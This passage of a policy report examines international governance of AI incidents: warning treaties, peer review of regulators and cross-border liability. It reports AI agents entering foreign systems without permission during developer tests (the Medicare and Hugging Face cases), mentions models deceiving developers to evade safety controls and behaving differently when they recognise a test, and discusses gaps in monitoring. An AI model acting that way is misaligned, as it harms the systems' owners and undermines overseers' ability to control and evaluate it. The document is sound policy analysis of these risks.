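Under the European, Californian and New York rules, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of an incident. If these limits had applied to the Medicare incident, OpenAI's message of 10 September would have met a 15-day limit only if the company had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. The message would have missed a 72-hour limit if the company had learned of it at any time in August.

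California's limit probably did not apply. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade safety controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads files on a health portal would rarely qualify. The European definition is broader because it includes breaches of fundamental rights, which could cover a leak of medical data. But it is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only in its own tests.

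The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report such incidents, although many of the leading developers are American. Some federal rules require companies to report cyberattacks against them, but not harm their own models cause to others. The California office may forward a report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If the federal government promised other countries prompt warnings today, it would depend on voluntary disclosure by companies and on state laws it has said it wants to remove.

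None of these laws requires the authorities to pass a report on to an affected foreign country. The EU's AI Act allows them to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, and a treaty could require them to do so.

### Which incidents should trigger a warning

An article in the magazine Foreign Policy proposes the post-Chernobyl agreement as a model. According to a Persian summary by Mehr News Agency, it describes a scenario in which an AI agent attacks a French company from a data centre in the Gulf. The company can see only that a powerful intrusion is coming from someone else's infrastructure. Its government must quickly decide whether this is a crime, an experiment out of control or a foreign intelligence operation, and a mistake could lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack. Under the proposal, states, large AI companies and providers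 of computing power would have to name someone to manage each cross-border incident and give technical information to those affected. To turn this into a treaty, negotiators would have to adapt each clause of the nuclear duty, beginning with what triggers it.

The nuclear duty to warn applies to a release that could matter for safety in another state. That test is vague, and a similarly vague one would work worse for AI. Radiation experts can calculate where the wind will carry a release and what dose people will receive, but nobody can make a comparable forecast for an AI agent loose in a network, because the harm depends on what the agent finds there.

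A treaty limited to serious harm might exclude the Medicare incident, while one that covered every AI incident would soon send the contact points more reports than they could handle. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, according to Huxiu. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025. These totals measure different things, and they show how much the number of incidents depends on the definition used.

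A short list of observable events would be easier to apply. A state would have to send a warning if:

- an agent entered a computer system in another state without permission;
- an agent disrupted an essential service there, such as a hospital or power grid;
- a model escaped or was stolen, so that people outside the developer's control could run it;
- the developer could not stop an agent that was able to reach foreign systems.

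A developer can check each of these without predicting how bad the consequences will be. The EU's radiation alert system works similarly, since a government's decision to protect its population triggers it. The list would also catch trivial cases, such as an agent that gets into a forgotten test server. Those alerts are worth accepting, because an unnecessary alert takes up a few hours of an official's time, while a missing one may leave an intruder in a hospital's systems for weeks.

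The list would not cover a case in which a developer discovers that a customer has used its model to help make a biological weapon, if no agent has broken into anything. Such weapons were among the dangers that Agence France-Presse expected the two presidents to discuss. States could add such cases to the list, but handling them is closer to police work, and a public alert might warn the suspect.

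### Who should send it

An AI incident may involve three countries, as in the earlier hospital example. If the treaty required only the single "responsible" state to warn the others, each government could wait for another to accept that it was responsible.

It would be better to bind every party that learns of the incident, whether through its own agencies or from a company under its jurisdiction. The victim's government might then receive two or three reports of the same event, which would be a nuisance but do little harm if they agree. If they disagree, the government would at least know that it has a problem.

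Private companies hold most of the relevant information. Nuclear regulators can get such information through licensing and inspections, whereas a government may not even know that an AI developer is running a test. Each party would therefore have to promise to pass a law like California's, but with a lower threshold and covering companies that operate agents as well as those that train models. Data centres could do less, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and where its network traffic goes, but usually not what an agent is trying to do. Its most useful duty would be to preserve records that investigators need.

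The Hugging Face case also shows the need for a clause that the nuclear convention lacks. When a victim notices an attack first, its government should be able to ask all parties whether one of their developers' agents is responsible, and every party should have to answer. The IAEA made a similar inquiry after the 2017 ruthenium release, and no country admitted to knowing the source. The treaty could make empty denials harder by requiring a government to check with its major developers before replying and to name the ones it asked. A government could still lie, but it would have to involve several companies in the lie or risk one of them contradicting it.

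Asking other states about an intrusion is risky because it tells all of them that the victim has noticed the intruder, and one of them may be the attacker. A government that suspects deliberate espionage would probably prefer to keep quiet and watch, so the treaty should give it the right to ask without requiring it to.

### How soon

For AI, a deadline in hours would be more useful than the nuclear convention's "forthwith", because the warning may have to pass through several organizations. Under California's 15-day rule, a developer could report on the last permitted day to an office in Sacramento, which might forward the report to Washington, which might then inform the affected foreign government. That government could wait more than two weeks for the warning without anyone breaking the law.

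Negotiators could require developers to tell their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident on the list, and require the government to tell the affected state at once. Companies seldom understand an intrusion after one day, so the first message need only identify the system at risk. Further details could follow, as under the nuclear convention, which lets states report the data they have and send updates later. The developer should also be free to contact the victim directly, as OpenAI did when it wrote to Canberra, and send the authorities a copy.

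A 24-hour limit is of little use if nobody looks for incidents. The treaty would have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do on outside networks and to check those records at set intervals. If OpenAI had checked thoroughly every week, it could have discovered the Medicare incident by 25 June, well over a month earlier than it did. The treaty could also start the time limit on the day such a check should have revealed the problem, so that a company could not gain time by failing to look.

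Monitoring of this kind will never be complete. People cannot read everything that large numbers of agents do, so companies will rely on programs to flag suspicious behaviour, and these will miss some of it. Developers also release models that anyone can download and run, and they have no record of how those models are then used. Only the person or company running an agent on such a model can report an incident, and those using it to commit crimes will not do so.

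### What to disclose, and what to hold back

After a nuclear accident, neighbouring states need to know what the reactor released and where that material is heading. The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent needs details that help find and remove the agent: when it entered, which systems and accounts it used, which network addresses it came from, what data it copied, and whether the developer has stopped it.

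The same details help to show that an intrusion was an accident. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it was not under deliberate attack if agents got into its sensitive infrastructure. An assurance alone would achieve little, but if the sender lists the computers its agent entered and says when it will shut the agent down, the victim can check the list against its own records and see whether the activity stops on time.

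This would prove that the sender controlled the agent and had told the truth about what it did, but not that nobody had ordered the intrusion, since a spy agency could stop its agent just as promptly and claim it had malfunctioned. The best evidence of intent is in the developer's instructions to the agent and the records of the test. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack independently, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American organisation's account of an attack on China. A treaty could provide for investigators from a third country, though governments would hesitate to let them into a leading AI laboratory.

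Unlike a warning about fallout, an AI alert can also create a new danger, because explaining how an agent broke in may help others do the same. The nuclear convention lets recipients use information freely unless the sender marks it as confidential. An AI treaty should reverse that rule for technical details. All parties would learn that an incident had happened and what kind of system it affected, but only the victim and the maker of the faulty software would learn the method until the software was fixed. The secrecy would need an end date, because other users of the software would be at risk without knowing it.

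Even limited disclosure requires trust. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which software flaws its agencies may keep secret for intelligence use. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to a ministry within two days. Each government could reasonably fear that the other would exploit a reported flaw before it was fixed. The first alert could therefore identify the computers the victim should disconnect without explaining the flaw, and the details could be handled directly with the software maker.

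### Military systems

The nuclear convention leaves out weapons, and states would certainly demand a similar exception for AI. That exception might exclude incidents as serious as one reported from the spring of 2026. According to Huxiu, which relies on a CNN report based on four sources, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment. Huxiu suggests that the incident led to the alert channel, but neither government has linked the two.

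A treaty with a military exception would not cover that case. Even without the exception, the United States might not have warned China, because it would have had to admit that it tracked a Chinese ship and nearly boarded it over a chatbot's mistake. The two governments have agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officers may admit more to each other on a private line than their governments would under a treaty. Bessent has said that Trump and Xi also agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

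Armed forces and intelligence agencies can use the same models as civilian customers, so an exception for every military use would let a government withhold almost any report by claiming a military connection. A narrower exception could cover only a state's deliberate operations. The duty to warn would then apply if a military AI agent exceeded its instructions and threatened civilians abroad. States might still conceal such a case, but doing so would breach the treaty.

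### Would anyone own up?

AI incidents release no fallout that other countries can detect with air filters. They do leave traces in the victim's computers, which is how Hugging Face noticed the July attack, but a capable agent may delete or disguise them. Even clear traces may lead only to a rented server. A government whose companies hold the best evidence can therefore stay silent with less fear of exposure than the Soviet Union had after Chernobyl in 1986.

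Other pressures partly make up for this. Many people inside a company may know about an incident, and California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A developer that sells to foreign governments also stands to lose more by concealing an intrusion than by admitting it. OpenAI eventually told the Australian government, though no treaty required it to.

Aviation, which the Foreign Policy article also takes as a model, offers another way to encourage reporting. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can generally avoid a penalty. AI regulators could similarly waive fines for developers that report incidents promptly. They should still require those developers to compensate the people they harmed, because otherwise the victims would bear the losses.

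### The case for the health regulations

The main alternative to the nuclear model is the International Health Regulations of 2005, the treaty under which states report disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO). A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and polio. It must report any other event that meets at least two of four criteria: the event has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it may spread abroad, or it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

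The regulations have two advantages as a model for AI. First, the duty to report falls on the state where the outbreak appears, which need not know where the disease came from. A government could similarly report that an unknown AI agent was moving through its hospitals without working out who had built it. Second, WHO can act on information from doctors, journalists or other governments. It can ask the state to verify a report, and the state must give a first answer within 24 hours. If the state will not cooperate and the danger justifies it, WHO may share the information with other countries. After the ruthenium release, the IAEA had no comparable power to press a government that denied involvement.

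These rules have not always worked well in practice. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Reporting can also hurt the state that does it. South Africa told WHO about the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A government that reported a runaway AI agent might fear that other countries would ban its companies' products.

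The two incidents of 2026 show why neither model is enough on its own. Hugging Face noticed an attack without knowing its source, a situation the health regulations cover. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered what its own agent had done, so a duty on Australia to report would have been useless until OpenAI disclosed it. An AI treaty would need to place the nuclear duty on the state that knows the source and the health duty on the state that sees the effects.

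A treaty on AI incidents would also need an office to match a report from a government that has found an intruder with one from a government whose company has lost control of an agent. After Chernobyl, states could agree on a warning treaty within five months partly because the IAEA already existed and could receive the messages. AI has no such agency. A small centre staffed around the clock might be enough to begin with, since its first task would be to put the two governments in touch.

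## Could states review each other's oversight of frontier AI developers?

A government can warn others of an AI incident only if it can find out what its developers' AI agents are doing. Peer review could show whether it can. As in the nuclear reviews, foreign officials would question the regulator and leave inspections to it. They would therefore not need access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

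Reviewers would want to know whether the state has a competent regulator, whether officials can test models before release, what they can order a developer to do after an incident, and who would act in an emergency. No state has agreed to such a review yet.

### One review of a state that hosts a developer

Suppose the United States volunteered to be reviewed first, under the same steps as the nuclear reviews. Its national report would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Hugging Face attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

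| Subject | What another state might ask | Evidence the host could show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Who can stop the release of a dangerous model, and does the same office promote the industry? | The law that set up the office, its budget and technical staff, and a case in which it overruled a developer |
| Unreleased models | Which of last year's models did officials test first, and how long did they have? | A dated list of tests and of the changes developers made afterwards |
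| Incidents | Can officials make a developer stop an agent and hand over its records? | The legal power, and the time from discovery to report in each recent case |
| Emergency plans | Whom should a foreign government telephone at night, and who can cut off an agent in a data centre? | A list of contacts and the results of an exercise |

An honest American report in late 2026 would contain some awkward answers. The government's main testing body was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and the department exists to promote American business. The centre tests models and writes guidance but does not license developers. In February, NIST (2026) said the centre would "advocate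 for U.S. interests" in international discussions of testing. Japan's nuclear regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted the nuclear industry, so reviewers would have good reason to ask about the centre's independence.

Officials can examine unreleased models only if developers cooperate. Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for this in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking ability. A reviewing state would ask what happens when a developer refuses.

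The answer on incident reporting is less clear. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to the Reuters report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Reviewers would want to know which law requires this and what the deadline is. Australia's delegate could ask why it took 84 days for Canberra to hear about the Medicare intrusion.

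The reviewers might then record a weakness that the United States must report on at the next meeting, such as the lack of a federal office with legal power to demand an agent's records. They could not make Congress create such an office. But if the rules required the finding to be published, which the nuclear convention leaves to each state, American legislators and journalists could use it.

AI reviewers could check parts of the host state's report against their own evidence, whereas nuclear reviewers may never hear of a defect that the host leaves out. Once a developer has released a model, a competent foreign institute can test it and compare the results with the host's. Governments also have records of intrusions into their own networks. For unreleased models, however, reviewers would depend almost entirely on the host.

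### The parts that already exist

Several existing arrangements could supply parts of a review, but none requires a government to answer another's questions about how it regulates developers.

The best-qualified reviewers work in government testing institutes. Ten members formed a network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

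The institutes have tested models together. Japan's AI Safety Institute has published reports on the second exercise, which tested models in different languages, and the third, which tested AI agents. In the third, in 2025, Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, so it did not produce a verdict on any model. The network cannot demand access to a model, and its members do not examine each other's laws. But their staff have learned to compare results and debate methods, which is much of what a reviewer does.

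The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023, could be a model for the written reports. The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting framework in which developers answer the same questions about how they apply the code. The questions cover seven areas, including how a company identifies risks, protects its models from theft and deals with incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among the first twenty or so organisations to respond.

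The answers are public and follow one format, so readers can see where a company has been vague. However, companies take part voluntarily and describe their own conduct, and the OECD does not verify their answers. A state review could use the same format for governments and give reviewers the right to ask follow-up questions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also meant to provide outside checks on developers. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promised to monitor its models and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have a board committee receive the reports, according to the text in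 The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, so each company can apparently choose its own auditor. The findings go to the company's board, much as those of WANO, the nuclear operators' association, go to the plant's owner, so a foreign government would learn nothing from them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. It is the right question, although her firm sells such assessments and has a commercial interest in the answer. A government could license the auditors and require them to report serious findings to a regulator. Other states could then review how the regulator supervises the auditors.

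In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The experts summarise research and do not prescribe policy or inspect anyone, but in September 2026 they examined the Hugging Face attack and concluded that existing safeguards had failed. Secretary-General António Guterres invited specialists from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The panel's findings could help reviewers decide what to ask, but the Dialogue, with more than 190 governments, is too large to question one regulator in detail.

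Some governments want a stronger institution. In September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, though press reports often attribute it to 22 nations. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

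The appeal is not binding and does not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He told the news agency AWP that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against developers, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, but a review could add to the pressure he wants, since other governments could publicly ask a host government why it had not enforced its own laws. In November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) added a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

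### How Britain lost early access and got it back

In September 2026, British testers learned how much their access to American models depended on Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It had usually tested new American models before release, but on 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it early access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

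Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. According to Politico's sources, cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or officials had not applied it consistently.

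Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for a change, and the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

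The American position was understandable, because a government may want to know what a model can do before a foreign agency handles it. A treaty could let the host country test first. But Britain, a close ally with expert testers, had no right to access. It lost access at the United States' request and regained it through lobbying. The press reports do not mention similar access for Kenya, Singapore or the other members of the institutes' network.

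A review that required foreign officials to test every new model would therefore be fragile. A safer design would require the host to show what its own officials had tested and found, and would treat foreign access as a useful check. A treaty could also require a host that blocks a foreign test to tell the other parties and explain why. Washington would then at least have had to defend its request to the other parties as well as to one minister.

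### Few peers, unsettled tests and frequent releases

India could question Canada closely about its pressure tubes because India runs similar reactors. Each nuclear review group can include four or five countries with operating plants, but nearly all of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China. Each would be the only country in its group with major AI developers unless they were put in the same group, where any probing question might look like an attempt to learn a rival's secrets.

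But reviewers do not have to come from a host state. AISI's testers know American models well, and other governments can learn from those testers. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI security and testing. States without such expertise can still ask useful questions about emergency contacts and past incidents, since their hospitals may need the warning. A review group could combine a few experienced institutes with countries that mainly use the technology.

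Deciding what counts as a good test is harder. In July 2026 the institutes published their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), but it covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the guidance omits the tests most relevant to it. The institutes plan to address agents next, and UK AISI acknowledges that testers have not settled on how to evaluate a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

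Two competent institutes can also reach different results on the same model. A model may fail a task because the tester gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Testers try to avoid this through capability elicitation, adjusting the instructions and tools until the model performs as well as it can. An institute with little time or computing power may stop too early and report that a dangerous model is harmless. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A regulator's reassuring result may therefore be due to a weak test or a model that recognised the test.

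States can review each other's oversight before they agree on methods. They already do this under the nuclear convention, which has no numerical standards. AI reviewers could ask how long officials spent trying to elicit the model's capabilities, how they checked whether it behaved differently during testing, and which result would have led them to oppose release. But the reviewers could not honestly certify the host state's models as safe.

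The timetable of the nuclear reviews would also need to change. Reports for the April 2026 meeting covered events only up to March 2025, so an AI review on those dates would have missed the EU's duty to report serious incidents and California's reporting law. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 only three weeks apart, but laws and staffing usually change more slowly than models, so a full review of the regulator every three years might still be adequate. In between, the host state could answer a short set of questions each year and, within perhaps 90 days of any serious incident, explain how it responded.

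Developers will object that the reports reveal trade secrets, and security officials will object that the reports help attackers. Test questions also need to stay secret, because developers may train a model on published questions, which makes its later scores meaningless. Scale AI, a company that works with CAISSI, built a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It kept the questions secret but reported that the best of roughly 30 models answered about two-thirds correctly, and that models usually answered questions they had flagged as potentially harmful. A host government could give reviewers the same kind of summary without disclosing the questions.

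Canada's AI safety institute recommends this approach, which it calls "selective disclosure", alongside openness about an evaluation's purpose and method. For more sensitive material, a few reviewers with security clearance could read documents in the host's offices. The host should also have to list what it withholds and give reasons, because otherwise it could easily cite security to avoid any embarrassing question.

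### What a bad aviation audit costs

The main weakness of the nuclear reviews is that a state can ignore the findings with few consequences. Better questions and faster reports would not correct this. In civil aviation, by contrast, a country's airlines can lose access to foreign airports after a bad review.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. Its first audits, from 1996, were voluntary and confidential. States made them compulsory from 1999 and later agreed to publish the main results. ICAO's auditors examine a country's aviation laws, its inspectors' skills, how it licenses airlines and whether it gets safety problems fixed. If they find an immediate risk that the authority has failed to deal with, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO cannot ground aircraft, but other governments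 can use the finding to refuse flights.

In 2015, for example, ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand's aviation authority certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO published its safety concern in June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from opening routes there. The European Union considered the case but imposed no ban, which shows that foreign authorities made their own judgements. Thailand set up a new aviation authority that year and began to recertify its airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until April 2025.

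In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Each state would regulate its own companies, and a new international organisation would certify states whose regulation met agreed standards. Certified states would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified states, and might also deny those states the specialised chips that developers need. Governments have not created the organisation.

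The proposal identifies the right object of review, but its penalty would be hard to apply. Customs officers can't tell whether a factory used a particular model to design a valve, and by 2026 a ban on every product made with AI would affect much of ordinary trade. Other countries would also have less leverage over the United States than they had over Thailand. Thai airlines needed foreign airports, whereas much of the world wants American AI, so a small country that refused it would mainly hurt its own companies.

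A narrower penalty could be to stop automatically accepting a state's tests. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, states accept each other's certificates of airworthiness if they meet international minimum standards. An AI treaty could require its parties to accept the tests of any host whose regulator had passed review. If the regulator had failed, the developer would have to submit its model to the buyer's own testers, or to an institute they trusted, before selling it to hospitals, power companies or government offices, but it could still sell to everyone else.

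A developer would then have a financial reason to want a credible regulator at home, since one accepted test costs less than twenty separate ones. The buyers' governments could impose the requirement without the host country's permission. One small country would have little influence, but developers would want to keep access to the European Union's market, or to the combined market of the 20 countries behind the September appeal if they acted together. Professional auditors would have to judge the regulator, as they do in aviation, because a host that took part in a consensus decision could veto a finding that its own regulator had failed.

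Refusing recognition would not keep out models that people can download and run themselves. It also would not directly prevent an accident before release, when the model is not yet on sale. But the review could require a host state to show that its regulator supervises internal tests. A developer that wanted its next model used in foreign hospitals would then have a reason to accept inspectors long before the model was ready for sale.

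## Could a liability treaty compensate victims of AI harm abroad?

Reviews of regulators may prevent some accidents, but they don't compensate people already harmed by AI. After a nuclear accident in a country that belongs to the liability treaties, a foreign victim knows whom to sue and in which court, and doesn't have to prove negligence. Someone harmed by an AI agent from abroad has to argue all three points. A similar treaty for AI could settle them, which would help a great deal with moderate losses. Compensation for large losses would depend on which countries paid into the system, and some losses are too large for any system to repay.

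### Suing a developer in another country

Suppose the developer in the earlier hospital example is in California, the customer is in Singapore and the hospital is in Lisbon. The agent corrupts the hospital's records, the hospital cancels a week of operations, and a patient dies.

The hospital can sue the developer in Portugal. The court would probably hear the case because the damage happened there, and it would normally apply Portuguese law under EU rules. In an ordinary negligence claim, the hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss, but the design documents and test results are in California. An American statute lets parties to foreign lawsuits ask a federal judge for documents in the United States. But the judge can refuse, and the hospital may not know what to ask for because it has never seen the developer's files.

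If the hospital won, it could collect from any assets the developer had in the EU. Collecting in the United States would be harder. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which countries enforce each other's civil judgments. California and most other states enforce foreign money judgments under their own laws if the foreign court had proper jurisdiction over the defendant. A developer would dispute the Portuguese court's jurisdiction if it had never done business in Portugal and its model got there through somebody else's agent.

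The hospital could avoid this problem by suing in California, where it would also have better access to documents. But the developer could ask the judge to send the case to Portugal as a more convenient court, and American judges give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of court than to an American's.

Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. Even this small claim, which went no further, raised the questions of which court had jurisdiction, whose law applied and whether OpenAI was responsible for its chatbot's words.

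### What Europe dropped and what Paris promised

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused its system's behavior. Victims would still have had to show the fault itself. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

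The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats AI systems and other software as products, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, so people can claim for death, injury, property damage or loss of data from a defective system without proving carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim, and not for property or data they use solely for work, so in the Lisbon case the patient's family might have a claim but the hospital would not. The directive would also probably not cover a model that a company outside the EU was still testing in-house, like those that attacked Hugging Face.

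The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, has published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares it with the EU rules. Such a statement can clarify existing law but gives victims no new claim.

The Paris Call of November 2026 addresses compensation directly but briefly. Its policymakers undertook to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Their two stated aims, to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty, are broadly those of the nuclear accident conventions.

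The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without "teeth" and regulators to follow it up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft endorsed the declaration, but according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not.

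### A nuclear bargain for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear rules most directly. It proposes making the developers of frontier models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, though a developer could still object that a victim had failed to limit their own losses. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue nobody else. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to buy insurance.

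Trout relies on insurance both to pay victims and to change how developers behave. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster has little financial reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. He also worries that the companies that most underestimate the danger will grow fastest. Insurance replaces an uncertain future cost with a premium that these companies must pay now.

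He expects insurers to act partly as regulators. American nuclear insurers formed a single pool that sends engineers to inspect plants and gives the owners recommendations. A mutual insurer owned by the power companies requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects them. When managers at one power company ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs.

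Trout makes a good case for strict liability. The Lisbon hospital did nothing to create the risk and could not have judged the model's safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group with its own model bill, compares frontier AI to blasting or storing explosives, which already carry strict liability under American law. The comparison may not persuade a court, because judges usually reserve strict liability for uncommon activities, and millions of people use AI every day. A treaty or statute could impose strict liability without relying on the comparison.

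### Who would count as the operator?

A nuclear plant has one licensed operator, but in the Lisbon case at least three parties could count as the operator: the Californian developer, the Singaporean customer and the company that owns the data centre.

The data centre's owner is the easiest party to exclude from liability. The owner usually cannot see what the agent is doing, so making it liable would add insurance costs without improving safety much. Its position resembles that of the nuclear suppliers that the conventions protect from liability.

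The choice between developer and customer is harder. Trout favours the developer, citing economic studies which find that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Customers can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous or as the developer knows more about it than they do. A treaty that held the customer liable might also leave victims with a defendant that could not pay. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. The company is easy to identify if the chatbot's advice is wrong, but a start-up may have neither the skill to find the fault nor the money to compensate patients.

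According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers use their contracts with business customers to shift liability onto smaller firms. If an AI treaty let companies shift the cost by contract, as the nuclear conventions do, a powerful developer could pay the victim and then recover the money from its weakest customer. The treaty could forbid this unless the customer had broken clear safety instructions.

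Exclusive liability is the part of Trout's plan that transfers worst to AI. Nuclear suppliers deliver parts and leave, whereas an AI customer chooses the task, gives the agent its passwords and decides whether anyone supervises it. Customers would have less reason to be careful if victims could never sue them. A better treaty would make the developer liable in every case, and the customer liable as well if he removed safeguards or intended the harm. This would be less simple than channelling all liability to the developer and would save less on litigation, but the hospital would still have one defendant it could always sue.

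Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they argue that AI companies should likewise be liable for misuse of their systems. The Paris Convention is stricter and makes operators liable for stolen material even if their security was good. That stricter rule is defensible for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can monitor users and cut them off.

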